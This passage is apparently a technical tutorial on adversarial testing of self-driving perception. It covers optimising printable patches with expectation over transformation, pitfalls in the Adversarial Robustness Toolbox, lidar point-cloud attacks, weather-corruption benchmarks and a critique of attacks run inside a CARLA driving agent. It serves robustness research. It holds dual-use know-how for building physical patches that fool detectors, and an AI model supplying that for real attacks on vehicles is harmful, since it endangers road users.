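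Segmentation tests apply the same overlap ratio, intersection over union (IoU), to pixels. If a pedestrian covers 1,200 pixels and the model labels 900 of them as pedestrian, along with 300 background pixels, the IoU is 900 / 1,500 = 0.6. Erasing this pedestrian lowers the mean IoU over ten classes by only 0.06, so the tester needs the IoU for each class. The module index of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lists no wrapper for segmentation models, and Adversarial Library covers only pixel changes for these models, so a tester who wants a patch attack has to write it.

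### Building a patch that survives printing

SecML-Torch's *Adversarial Patch Attacks* runs PGD with a mask that confines the changes to one area of the image. In the demonstration, the classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. This is easier than attacking a car's perception with a printed patch, because PGD computes a separate pattern for each image and changes the pixel values directly. A printed patch has a single pattern that has to work in every frame as the car approaches.

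As HEART's guide explains, making such a patch resembles training a network, except that the model's weights stay fixed and the patch changes. The attacker looks for the patch p that maximises

J(p) = mean over x and t of L(f(A(x, p, t)), y) − a · N(p) − b · V(p)

Here x is a photograph of a road, t is one set of viewing conditions, and A pastes the patch into the photograph as it would look under those conditions. L is the loss of the model f, and y is the correct output. N and V are penalties for unprintable colours and rough texture, with weights a and b. At each step the program samples a few photographs and conditions, computes the gradient of J with respect to the patch, uses it to update the patch, and clips the colours to the valid range.

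#### Placing the patch

A camera maps a point at sideways distance X, height Y and forward distance Z to the pixel position (fX/Z, fY/Z), measured from the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. The program calculates this position for each of the patch's four corners. These positions determine how the flat square stretches into the four-sided shape that the camera sees, and the program fills that shape with the patch. Each filled pixel is a weighted average of nearby patch pixels, which lets the gradient pass back to the patch.

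The same formula gives the size of the patch in the image. With a 60-degree field of view, the 384×160 image from earlier sections has a focal length of about 333 pixels. A 30 cm patch is then 20 pixels wide at 5 metres, 10 at 10 metres and 5 at 20 metres. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop, and at that distance the patch is only seven pixels wide. With five times the horizontal resolution, it would be 36 pixels wide. Many demonstrations use far larger patches. ART's DPatch attack uses a 40×40 pixel patch by default, which would correspond to a 30 cm print at 2.5 metres.

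#### Averaging over views and lighting

Expectation over transformation (EOT) maximises the average loss over many random conditions, such as distance, angle, brightness and blur, instead of the loss for a single view. Suppose patch A gives losses of 6.0, 0.3 and 0.3 at three distances, and patch B gives 2.5 at each. Patch A is better for a single-view attack at the first distance, but B is better under EOT because its average loss is 2.5 and A's is 2.2.

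The average can still be misleading. If A reached 9.0 at the first distance, its average would be 3.2 and EOT would select it, although it would probably fool the model at only one of the three distances. The tester should therefore judge the finished patch by the share of views in which it works.

The range of conditions a patch is optimised for is part of the threat model. If the range is too narrow, the patch fails outdoors. If it includes views that never occur, such as a road sign turned by 90 degrees, optimising for them makes the patch weaker in the views that do occur.

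*RAUCA* (2024), an attack that covers a whole vehicle with an adversarial texture, shows how to separate the conditions for making a pattern from those for testing it. The researchers optimised the texture in the CARLA driving simulator under 16 kinds of weather, at 20 locations for each. They then tested it at other locations, both in the same weather and in 16 new kinds, which included a dust storm and a rainy night. (They also stuck printed versions on 1:12 model cars and photographed them.)

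#### Penalising colours and texture

Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can, so the attacker prints a chart of colours, photographs it and records the colours in the photo. A common penalty, N(p), sums the distance from each patch pixel's colour to the nearest recorded colour. If the lightest printed grey has a value of 0.9 in the photo, a pure white pixel of 1.0 adds 0.1 to the penalty.

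The texture penalty, known as total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so pushes the optimiser towards larger blobs of colour. This is useful because fine detail disappears at a distance. A chequerboard of single black and white pixels, for example, turns into uniform grey when the camera records it at half the resolution, and any effect that depended on the pattern is lost. If the weights a and b are too high, the result is a smooth patch that has no effect on the model, so the tester has to try several values.

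### What the library supplies

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) documents several patch attacks in *art.attacks.evasion*. AdversarialPatchPyTorch is the most general, and HEART's *How To Simulate Patch Attacks* runs it on an object detector. The table compares what ART offers with what the attacker in the threat model needs.

| Step | Supplied by ART | Left to the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | random rotation, scale and distortion; a function that fits a finished patch to four given corners | the camera model that computes the corners |
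| Views and lighting | random views; random crops and brightness in RobustDPatch; separate EOT modules that alter the whole image | realistic ranges; shadows or glare on the patch alone |
| Unprintable colours | no documented setting | the colour chart and the penalty |
| Rough texture | no documented setting | the penalty |
| Final test | a function that applies a finished patch to new images | new images and views; control patches |

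Each penalty takes only a few lines of code, but `generate` runs the whole optimisation, so the tester has to modify the attack class or write a separate loop to add them. ART's attack on object trackers, AdversarialTexturePyTorch, does accept the patch's four corners in every video frame while it optimises, so it could be a good starting point for someone who has a camera model.

Several default settings produce an unrealistic patch without any warning. AdversarialPatchPyTorch has perspective distortion switched off. RobustDPatch has cropping, rotation and brightness changes switched off and draws only one sample at a time, so it doesn't train the patch to withstand these changes unless the tester changes the settings. Even with rotation on, it uses only multiples of 90 degrees. By default, AdversarialPatchPyTorch scales the patch to between 0.1 and 1 relative to the model's input, so it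 never trains on a patch as small as a 30 cm print at 10 metres, which is only about 6% of the height of the 384×160 image.

AdversarialPatchPyTorch has a default learning rate of 5.0, which suits pixel values from 0 to 255. If the values run from 0 to 1 and the tester selects the PGD optimiser, every step changes each colour value by 5, and clipping then sets it to 0 or 1. The attack is also targeted by default, so a tester who passes the true labels without changing that setting gets a patch that helps the model predict them.

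For a sign classifier, GRAPHITE is the ART attack closest to the printed-patch attacker in the threat model. It makes stickers and averages across 100 random transformations, including rotations of up to 30 degrees, changes in brightness and slight blur. The distance range is zero by default, so the tester has to widen it to represent an approaching car. The black-box version needs only the model's final answer, but its default settings allow 20,000 queries in one stage alone. The attacker in the threat model watches the car only ten times, so he would have to run GRAPHITE on his substitute network.

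ARES is an alternative to the five libraries compared earlier. According to THU-ML's *Attacking Object Detection Models*, it runs whole-image and patch attacks on detectors from the mmdet collection and uses COCO, a set of everyday photographs, by default. A tester with a driving model first has to convert the driving images to COCO's format.

#### Tests of the finished patch

HEART's guide recommends training and testing a patch on different images, since a patch can overfit like any trained model. If the patch does poorly on the test images, the remedies are to train it on more images, for more steps, and with more variation in scale and rotation.

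The guide also recommends masking or blurring the area of the patch as a simple baseline. Suppose a detector misses a stop sign in 70% of frames with the optimised patch, 60% with a plain grey square of the same size and 2% with nothing on it. The optimisation then adds ten percentage points, and most of the effect comes from covering the sign, which an attacker could do with grey tape.

### Patches rendered in a simulator

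A patch pasted into a photograph doesn't pick up the scene's shadows and reflections, and it covers anything that should be in front of it. A simulator avoids both problems by rendering the patch as part of the scene. CARLA-GeAR (Nesti et al., 2022) uses the CARLA simulator to do this. *Car-STAGE* (2025) describes it as a tool that automatically creates photorealistic datasets for testing neural networks against physical patches.

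*Embodied Active Defense* (2024) uses a CARLA-GeAR scene with patches on street billboards, rendered from several viewpoints with different objects placed at random. Versions with and without the patch let the tester compare the detector's output on otherwise identical frames, which is almost impossible to arrange on a real street.

A detector trained on real photographs may miss simulated cars even without an attack, so the tester has to check its accuracy on clean simulated frames first. If a dataset's patches were optimised against one network, testing another network on them is a transfer attack, and a good result may only mean that the patches didn't transfer. Recorded frames with a patch on a billboard also can't show how the car would react, which takes a closed-loop test.

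### Attacks on point clouds

None of the five general libraries attacks point clouds. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source system that attacks them. It links CARLA, which produces the street and the sensor data, with SUMO, which controls traffic, and Artery, which simulates radio messages between vehicles.

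One configuration file sets the weather, sensors, traffic and attack. At each time step, Artery advances the shared clock and SUMO moves the traffic. The framework then copies vehicle positions between SUMO and CARLA, and Artery sends the messages. Finally, the framework saves the sensor data or passes it to other driving software through ROS 2, a widely used system for connecting robot programs. The framework can also fake GPS positions and invent "ghost" vehicles that broadcast false locations, but the experiments cover only lidar. Attacks on camera images are left for later versions.

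The framework has three lidar attacks, all of which use the detector's gradients:

- **Moving points.** PGD shifts every point by at most ε, measured as an ordinary distance in space.
- **Removing points.** The attack scores each point by the size of its gradient, deletes the points with the highest scores, and recomputes the scores after each round.
- **Adding points.** The attack places 300 new points where the scores are highest, then shifts them to increase the loss.

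Anagnostopoulos and colleagues recorded 3,000 frames, or five minutes of driving, in one CARLA town with a 64-channel lidar. They used the recordings to attack SECOND, a 3D detector. The table shows how much of its clean mAP the detector kept when the attack moved points.

| Largest shift of a point | Share of clean mAP kept |
|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 99.85% |
| 1 cm | 98.77% |
| 3 cm | 93.28% |
| 5 cm | 89.07% |
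| 7 cm | 82.79% |
| 10 cm | 73.20% |

These are fairly mild losses for a white-box attack. Many lidars have distance errors of a few centimetres, and at 3 cm the detector loses less than 7% of its mAP even when the shifts are chosen to do harm. However, the attack may not have been at full strength. Its 40 steps of ε/30 are enough to reach the edge of the budget, but its loss function penalises moving points, which pulls them back. The researchers also don't report a control with random shifts, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the optimisation rather than from a 10 cm blur. They give only ratios, so the detector's original accuracy is unknown.

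The results for removed points again show how an average can hide a dangerous error. After the attack deleted 1% of the points, the detector kept 91.77% of its mAP, but in one example frame an object disappeared completely. In a scan of 100,000 points, 1% is 1,000 points, which could easily be all the points on a distant car.

Anagnostopoulos and colleagues conclude that moving points harms the detector more than adding them, but their figures don't clearly support this. Adding points with shifts of up to 50 cm left the detector with 78.46% of its clean mAP. This was more damaging than moving all points by 7 cm and less damaging than moving them by 10 cm, so the ranking depends on which distances one compares. They also measure how much each attack changes the cloud with the Chamfer distance, which averages the squared distance from each point to the nearest point in the other cloud. By that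 measure, the 50 cm addition is a smaller change (0.00126) than moving points by 3 cm (0.00182), yet it does about three times as much damage. But the Chamfer distance is a questionable basis for comparison, since 300 extra points hardly affect an average over a whole scan.

The abstract's phrase "under realistic conditions" applies to the simulated traffic but hardly to the attacker. All three attacks write directly into the digital point cloud, so they require the attacker in the earlier table who alters data between the sensor and the computer. Someone at the roadside could try to fake laser echoes, but a lidar sends its pulses in known directions and measures only how far each one travels, so a delayed or false echo can move a point only towards or away from the sensor. A tester can imitate this limit by keeping only the part of each shift δ that lies along the laser beam, which is (δ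 · u)u, where u is the unit vector in the beam's direction. This probably weakens the attack, because each point can then move along only one dimension instead of three.

### Corruption without an attacker

Fog, noise and a dirty lens can also make perception fail, without anyone optimising them. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) collected 38 kinds of image change from earlier research. The researchers discarded those that made driving impossible even for a person, such as turning the image upside down, and one that was too slow for live simulation. They tested the remaining 32 and released them as a library, PerturbationDrive. Each change has five intensities, and the strongest is just below the level at which the researchers could no longer understand the scene.

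The tests covered SegFormer, a segmentation model that labelled images from a simulated driving dataset, and DAVE-2, a network that turns camera images into steering and throttle commands. DAVE-2 drove ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. Each success rate below comes from 50 drives, one on each of the ten roads at each of five intensities.

| Image change | Mean IoU, SegFormer | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
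|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Higher contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Impulse noise was one of the two most harmful changes for segmentation but hardly affected driving. Higher contrast had no effect on segmentation but caused almost half of the Donkey Car drives to fail. A tester therefore can't assume that the worst corruption for one model is the worst for another. Even the same network design reacted differently in the two simulators, which Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute to differences in how the simulated cars move. The comparison between segmentation and driving doesn't prove that IoU is a bad predictor of driving, because the two systems are different networks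 with different tasks.

The claim that all the perturbations expose failures is too strong. With zigzag lines, DAVE-2 completed all 100 drives and SegFormer's IoU stayed at 0.66.

The researchers also trained both models further on altered images and tested them in simulated weather. SegFormer's IoU rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain. DAVE-2's success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog and reportedly from 5% to 85% in darkness, but the 5% is probably a misprint. The table lists seven failures for the original network in darkness, and its other success rates fit a total of 14 roads, so the figure should almost certainly be 50%. Both models also improved in clear weather, so some of the gain may come from the additional scenes and roads rather than from the alterations. Training on the same scenes without alterations would have shown how much.

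*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a newer version of the library that also works with CARLA. It adds moving effects, such as rain, smoke and drops that slide down the lens. It can also restrict a change to the pixels the model relies on most, usually found with GradCAM, a gradient-based method. This restriction brings the test closer to an attack, because it needs white-box access and targets the pixels that most affect the model's output, but the noise or blur itself is still generic.

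Another new feature searches for combinations of road and image change that make the car fail. By default it runs up to 7,500 simulations of 30 seconds each, or 62.5 hours of simulated driving. The search adjusts only four values: the number of turns, their sharpness, and the type and intensity of the image change. A patch attack on a 40×40 pixel area adjusts 4,800. The search can find a bad combination of fog and bends, but not an unfamiliar pattern that the network classifies as a green light.

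### Why passing one test doesn't imply passing the other

A corruption test estimates how often a model fails under typical conditions. An attack looks for the worst change in a set of permitted ones. If C is a collection of corruptions and B the set of images that the attacker may produce, the two tests measure

corruption: mean over c in C of L(c(x), y)

attack: max over x′ in B of L(x′, y)

**A model can pass the corruption test and still be fooled by an attack**, because harmful changes can be extremely rare among random ones. In the linear model with 184,320 equal weights from the first section, the worst change shifts the score about 430 times as far as a typical random change of the same size. If it takes 43 typical random shifts to change the model's answer, random noise will practically never do it, however many images the tester tries, but an attacker can do it with changes a tenth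 the size of the noise.

**The reverse can happen because fog usually lies outside B.** A simple fog effect that blends each pixel equally with white raises a dark value of 50 to about 153. That change of more than 100 grey levels is far outside a PGD test with a budget of 8, so even a perfect score on the test would leave the model's behaviour in fog unknown. Resistance to patches doesn't show how the model behaves in fog either, because fog changes the whole image.

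Lambertenghi and colleagues leave white-box perturbations to future work, so their success rates are evidence about bad weather and faulty cameras. Safety engineers need that evidence more often than evidence about attackers, but it can't replace a patch test if the threat model includes an attacker who can print a patch.

Testers can combine the two kinds of test, because a real patch also has to work in bad weather. They can apply PerturbationDrive's fog or rain to frames that already contain the patch, but they also need to test the same weather without the patch as a control. If a detector misses the sign in 75% of foggy frames with the patch and in 60% without it, the patch adds 15 percentage points to the miss rate, and fog accounts for more of the misses than the patch does.

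## Running library attacks inside a driving agent: a worked example

An attack on a recorded frame ends with a wrong box or label. In a moving car, a wrong output changes the steering and therefore the next frame, on which the attack must also work. Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022) tested this in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* by running four ART attacks inside an agent that drives in CARLA. The agent and the ART version are now old, but the experiment is still worth studying because the researchers published their settings and code. Several results also look different once one works out what the attacks were optimising.

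### How the agent turns an image into steering

In *Learning by cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained the agent in two stages. The first network learned to drive from a perfect map of the surrounding roads, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, which is the cheating in the title. They then used it to train a second network, which takes only a camera image as input and does the driving in the attack experiment.

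At each step, this network receives a 384×160 colour image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". It returns five waypoints, the points in the image that the car should reach at half-second intervals. For each waypoint, the network scores every cell of a 96×40 grid and averages the cells' positions, weighted by score. A fixed formula then converts these image points to positions on the road.

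Two simple controllers turn the waypoints into speed and steering. One sets the speed from the average distance between waypoints. If they are 2.8 metres apart, the car has to cover that distance every half second, which is about 20 km/h. If they bunch together, the target speed falls and the car brakes, so an attack that keeps them apart can make the car run a red light. The other controller fits a circular arc to the waypoints and steers towards a point on it. According to Chen and colleagues, the arc averages out errors in individual waypoints, so it should also weaken an attack that moves only one of them.

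### Connecting ART to the agent

This simplified version of the agent's loop shows where the attack goes:

```python
while env.tick():                        # advance the simulation
    rgb, speed, command = observe()
    rgb = attack.generate(x=rgb)         # the added line
    waypoints = network(rgb, speed, command)
    drive(controllers(waypoints, speed))
```

When the agent starts, it loads a second copy of the network, wraps it in ART's `PyTorchClassifier` and creates the attack object. Every frame then goes through `generate` before it reaches the copy that drives. Before the first run, a tester should give both copies the same frame and check that they return the same waypoints. If they don't, the attack is working on a different model from the one in control.

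Adding this line was not enough. The program crashed because ART passes only the image to the network, which also needs the speed and the command. Piazzesi and colleagues solved this by storing both values in global variables that the network reads directly. This works because the agent updates the variables before it calls `generate`. Otherwise, the attack would use the previous frame's values and, at a junction, might optimise the image for the wrong command.

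A tidier solution is a small wrapper that stores the speed and command and accepts only an image. It leaves the agent's network code unchanged, so it is easier to show that clean and attacked runs use the same agent.

ART also requires one row of scores per image. The modified network therefore returns its five waypoints as a row of ten numbers, and the agent turns the row back into five pairs of coordinates before driving. ART runs without an error, but it treats the ten coordinates as the scores of ten classes.

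### The attacks and their results

Two of the attacks need gradients, and two need only the model's predicted class. The table gives the settings Piazzesi and colleagues used.

| Attack | Needs | Method | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial transformation | predicted class | rotates and shifts the image | rotation up to 160°, shift up to 80%, one value of each |
| HopSkipJump | predicted class | finds an image in another class, then shrinks the change | ℓ2 norm, 10 iterations |
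| NewtonFool | gradients | lowers the probability of the original class | 10 iterations, η = 0.01 |
| Basic Iterative Method (BIM) | gradients | repeats the fast gradient sign step | ε = 0.2, steps of 0.1, 20 iterations |

In NewtonFool, η controls how aggressively the attack lowers the probability.

The car drove two routes in Town01, the simulated town where the network was trained, and two in Town02, which was new to it. A run counted as completed if the car reached its destination without a collision and averaged at least 10 km/h. Piazzesi and colleagues ran each route 30 times without an attack and 30 times with each attack, so each row below covers 120 runs.

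| Condition | Completed | Collisions | Timeouts | Red lights ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 19 | 5 | 28 of 417 (7%) |
| Spatial transformation | 97 | 18 | 5 | 26 of 420 (6%) |
| HopSkipJump | 62 | 56 | 2 | 162 of 339 (48%) |
| NewtonFool | 20 | 99 | 1 | 156 of 227 (69%) |
| BIM | 0 | 120 | 0 | none reached |

Running a red light didn't end a run, so a completed run was not necessarily a safe one. The percentages are more useful than the counts because a car that crashes early meets fewer lights. The car ignored fewer lights under NewtonFool than under HopSkipJump, but a much higher percentage of those it met.

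The researchers also watched videos of the runs. Under HopSkipJump, the waypoints kept changing direction, and the car sometimes turned too little and left the road. Under NewtonFool, the car had trouble staying in its lane. Under BIM, it turned right immediately and hit something in every run.

The totals hide large differences between routes. The next table shows completed runs out of 30.

| Route | Clean | Spatial transformation | HopSkipJump | NewtonFool |
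|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town01, one turn | 27 | 28 | 27 | 13 |
| Town02, one turn | 26 | 26 | 15 | 7 |
| Town01, several turns | 28 | 26 | 16 | 0 |
| Town02, several turns | 15 | 17 | 4 | 0 |

HopSkipJump did not change the number of completed runs on the easiest route. Piazzesi and colleagues write that most crashes under the attack happened in bad weather. However, the weather also differed between the routes with one turn and those with several, so the results can't separate the effects of weather and turns. On the hardest route, the agent failed half of its clean runs, so a tester who looked only at the attacked runs would blame the attack for many crashes that would have happened anyway.

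### What "class" means for waypoints

When ART looks for the highest-scoring class among ten coordinates, the "class" is simply the position of the largest number in the row.

The coordinates run from −1 to 1, left to right and top to bottom across the image. On a straight road at 20 km/h, with this agent's camera settings, the vertical coordinates of the five waypoints are about 0.50, 0.35, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.19, and the horizontal ones are close to 0. The largest of the ten numbers is the vertical coordinate of the nearest waypoint, because that waypoint appears lowest in the image. ART would report that coordinate as the second of ten classes.

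An attack can change this class, which ART would count as a success, with almost no effect on the car. For example, moving the nearest waypoint up by six pixels and the second one down by six is just enough to make the second coordinate the largest. On the road, this puts both waypoints about 3.9 metres ahead instead of 2.8 and 5.6. They are still on the same straight line, and the total distance to the last waypoint hasn't changed, so the target speed and steering barely change.

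A dangerous change in the waypoints can also leave the predicted class unchanged. Moving every waypoint left by 0.3 puts the nearest one 2 metres to the left and the farthest one more than 5 metres to the left, probably in the oncoming lane. The largest coordinate is still the same one, so an attack that relies on the predicted class would discard the most dangerous image it had found.

NewtonFool is designed to lower the "probability" of the predicted class, which here means moving the nearest waypoint up the image and away from the car. The weaving and the crashes were probably side effects of changing the image to do this, since the attacks were not designed to make the car crash.

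The same mismatch may explain why BIM always sent the car to the right. The agent calls `generate` without labels, so ART treats the network's prediction as the correct class. If the wrapper used cross-entropy loss, as ART classifiers usually do, BIM would try to raise the other nine numbers relative to the largest. Five of those nine are horizontal coordinates, and raising them moves the waypoints to the right. In the straight-road example, moving all five waypoints to the right edge of the image raises the loss from 1.97 to 2.52, while moving them to the left edge lowers it to 1.66.

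This explanation is a hypothesis, but it's easy to test. The tester could reverse the sign of the horizontal coordinates in the attacked copy of the network and leave the driving copy alone. If the hypothesis is right, the car should now turn left.

A better attack would use a loss that matches the attacker's goal. To push the car into the oncoming lane, the attack could minimise the average distance between the predicted waypoints and a set of points two metres to the left. To push the car off course in any direction, it could maximise the distance from the clean waypoints. This second version needs a random start, because the distance is zero at the original image and the attack has no direction to follow.

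None of the four attacks had such a loss, so the results are weak evidence of the worst an attacker could do. NewtonFool's 20 completed runs and HopSkipJump's 62 could well overstate the agent's robustness. BIM had already reached the maximum, so a better loss could only show that a smaller ε is enough.

### How large the BIM change was

The network normalises its own input with constants meant for pixel values from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.2 is on that scale. Each value can therefore change by up to 51 grey levels out of 255, which is 6.4 times the usual budget of 8. If every value changes by the full amount, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is about 86, compared with 69.3 for the 40×40 patch that turned from black to white in the earlier example.

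A change this large would look like heavy coloured noise, so it can't be "perceptually indistinguishable" from the original, which is how Piazzesi and colleagues describe adversarial examples in general.

The result shows that someone who can change every pixel by 51 grey levels can crash this agent every time, but it doesn't show what happens at 8 grey levels. To find out, a tester would repeat the runs at budgets of perhaps 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 grey levels and plot the completed runs against ε. The step size has to shrink as well, because a step of 0.1 is already three times the usual budget. Even at ε = 0.2, a step that large lets BIM reach the edge of the budget in two of its 20 iterations.

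### The cost of HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) designed *HopSkipJumpAttack* to reduce the number of queries a decision-based attack needs. The attack starts with an image that the model classifies differently from the original, such as random noise. A binary search between the two images then finds a point just across the boundary between their classes.

At that point, the attack tries many tiny random changes and checks the class after each one. It adds up the changes that stay in the wrong class, subtracts those that fall back into the original class, and takes the average, which points roughly in the direction of the gradient. The attack takes a step in that direction, halves the step until the image is in the wrong class, and starts again with a binary search. Unlike the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump uses the failed changes to choose its next step. After 1,000 queries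 on CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet, the median ℓ2 change was 0.56 for HopSkipJump and 2.78 for the Boundary Attack.

The number of random changes grows with each iteration t, as 100√t. The source code of HEART (2024), which extends ART's version of the attack, rounds this number down and limits it to a maximum that the user sets. Piazzesi and colleagues set the maximum to 1,000, which ten iterations never reach:

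100 + 141 + 173 + 200 + 223 + 244 + 264 + 282 + 300 + 316 = 2,243

Binary searches add to that count. Under the stopping rule in the original HopSkipJump paper, each search takes about 27 queries for an image of this size, which brings the total to around 2,500 queries per frame. ART's stopping rule may be looser, but the binary searches make up only about a tenth of the total.

The modified network can process only one image at a time, so the attack's 2,500 queries require 2,500 separate passes. If each pass takes 5 milliseconds, attacking one frame takes 12.5 seconds. The simulator doesn't advance during this time, so the other cars and the pedestrians stand still, whereas a real car travelling at 20 km/h would cover about 70 metres.

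At ten frames per second, the rate of the agent's training data, one minute of driving takes just over two hours to simulate, so 120 one-minute runs would take more than ten days on one machine. This is a practical reason to use few iterations, but doing so weakens the attack. The original paper tested the attack on ImageNet photographs, which have nearly as many pixel values as the agent's frames. Extra queries helped by reducing the median ℓ2 change from 9.75 after 1,000 queries to 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000.

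The altered frames therefore probably contained more noise than the attack needed. HEART's code could add a little more, because it returns the image after the last outward step and skips the published algorithm's final binary search. Some of HopSkipJump's effect on the driving may have come from this excess noise.

### Why rotation made no difference

Spatial transformation gave the strangest result in the experiment. The settings allowed a rotation of up to 160°, enough to turn the picture almost upside down, but the car completed 97 runs, compared with 96 without an attack.

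The agent's training doesn't explain the result. Its developers altered the training images with noise, blur, colour changes and missing pixels, but they don't list rotation among the changes. They did rotate the first network's map, but only by up to 5°.

The most likely explanation is that the driving network rarely received a rotated image. With one value each for rotation and shift, the attack has very few transformations to try. If the rotated frame has the same "class" as the original, the attack presumably counts it as a failure and returns the original frame. The class may well stay the same, because the network has learned to put the nearest waypoint lowest in the image and may do so whatever the image shows. ART might also reuse the transformation it chose for the first frame on all later frames. If it found none that worked on the first frame, it would then leave every later frame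 unchanged.

All of this is a hypothesis, and an earlier test doesn't fit it well. In his notes on the published code, Piazzesi reports a smaller test from his bachelor's thesis, with 12 runs per condition. The car completed all 12 clean runs but only 7 of the 12 with spatial transformation. If the attack had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The notes don't give the attack's settings, which may have differed from those used in the later runs.

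The ART version could also have changed in between. Piazzesi's notes list version 1.2.0, and the later paper cites the documentation for version 1.5.1. One saved frame from the later runs would show whether the attack had rotated anything.

### Who could carry out these attacks

The main limitation, which Piazzesi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the attacker has to capture the camera's images and alter them before the agent processes them. Car cameras usually send images over a cable, so this would take a serious physical break-in, and the researchers call such attacks "presently very difficult to apply". They still think manufacturers should take the threat seriously, because hackers have broken into vehicles remotely.

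The attacker here alters frames between the camera and the computer, and was rated very low for feasibility in the comparison of four attackers. HopSkipJump and spatial transformation are harder to carry out than the label "black-box" suggests. The attacker doesn't need the network's weights but does have to query the car's own network, about 2,500 times per frame for HopSkipJump.

A printed patch would have matched a more realistic attacker. Piazzesi and colleagues left patches out because adding them meant changing objects in the simulated world with the editor of Unreal Engine 4, the game engine that CARLA runs on. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has a patch attack, but putting a finished patch on a simulated billboard is a separate step from calling `generate` on a frame. CARLA-GeAR has since made that step easier.

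### What a repeat should add

**The most important missing control is random noise.** For BIM, the tester would raise or lower each pixel value by 0.2 at random. HopSkipJump and NewtonFool have no fixed budget, so the tester would measure the ℓ2 length of the change in each frame and add random noise of the same length to the original frame. If the car completes 62 runs under HopSkipJump and 90 with equal noise, most of the damage comes from how the attack chooses its pixel changes. If it completes 65 with noise, the attack does little more damage than a noisy camera would.

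The researchers also tested faults with PyTorchFI, a tool that changes values inside a running network. They made five runs on each of four routes for every setting. When they replaced the output of one randomly chosen neuron with a value between −1,000 and 1,000, the car completed only 4 of 20 runs. When they changed a single weight within the same range, it completed 16 of 20. These values are extreme, but no one chose them to cause a crash, so a high crash rate isn't enough to show that an attack found a subtle weakness.

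The tester should also save the original and altered frames, and the waypoints and "class" before and after the attack. Two uncompressed 8-bit frames take up about 370 kilobytes, so one minute of driving needs around 220 megabytes. Saving every tenth frame would be enough to notice that an attack has no effect. The altered values should be rounded to whole grey levels before they reach the network, because a camera's 8-bit image can't represent smaller changes.

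Piazzesi and colleagues used the same random seed for every run, so the other vehicles and the pedestrians always started in the same places. The 120 runs per condition are therefore repeats of a few scenes, and a margin of error calculated as if they were independent would be too small. Thirty runs would be more informative if each used a different seed. The tester should run each seed once without an attack and once with each attack, then count the scenes in which the car succeeds normally but fails under attack.

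Finally, each frame needs a time limit. At ten frames per second, the attacker has at most 100 milliseconds, enough for 20 passes of 5 milliseconds each. HopSkipJump wouldn't finish its first binary search in that time. BIM could complete a few steps, and with the published settings two are enough to reach the limit of the perturbation budget. If an attack runs out of time, the simulator should use the original frame, or apply the previous frame's perturbation if the attacker could reuse it.

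## Measuring the effect on the whole driving system in simulation

The agent that Piazzesi and colleagues attacked had only two simple controllers between its network's waypoints and the wheels. In other driving programs, an attack has to get past more components before the car does anything wrong. A tracker may keep a record of an object that the detector misses for a few frames, a controller may smooth out a brief swerve, and a fixed rule may override the model.

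A wrong output can also be irrelevant to the drive. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that an attack's effect on the precision of a 3D object detector was independent of its effect on driving safety. The attacks tended to make the detectors report nonexistent objects at the roadside, which sharply lowered precision but hardly affected how the car drove.

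### Why a car may stop for a sign its detector misses

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. Earlier studies had reported only how often a detector missed the sign in single frames.

The researchers printed full-size signs with patches from three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE). They filmed the signs beside a real road from 45 metres down to 4 metres, then ran four detectors on the videos to measure detection rates over nine distance ranges. In the SVL simulator, they had a car approach a stop sign and randomly deleted its detections to match the measured rates. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a speed controller from OpenPilot. It made ten approaches at each speed, from 25 to 35 mph.

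| Attack | Detector | Average miss rate, 4–45 m | Approaches in which the car passed the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The patch accounts for less than five percentage points of the 71.2% miss rate. YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign beyond 20 metres, and its average miss rate for that sign, calculated in the same way, is 66.4%.

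The average also gives every distance the same weight, although the car only has to detect the sign before it reaches its braking distance, which was about 15 metres at 30 mph. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the sign with the SIB patch in 90.4% of frames, and the tracker kept following the sign through the missed frames. With Apollo's settings, a tracker starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. If the detector misses 9.6% of frames at random, the chance that it misses any given six in a row is less than one in a million. That chance rises to about 5% at a 60% miss rate and 89% at a 98% miss rate.

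These chances hold only if misses are independent from frame to frame, as they were in the simulation. On a real road, consecutive frames look nearly the same, so a detector that misses the sign once will probably miss it again. Long runs of misses would be more common, so the simulation may have made the attacks look weaker than they are.

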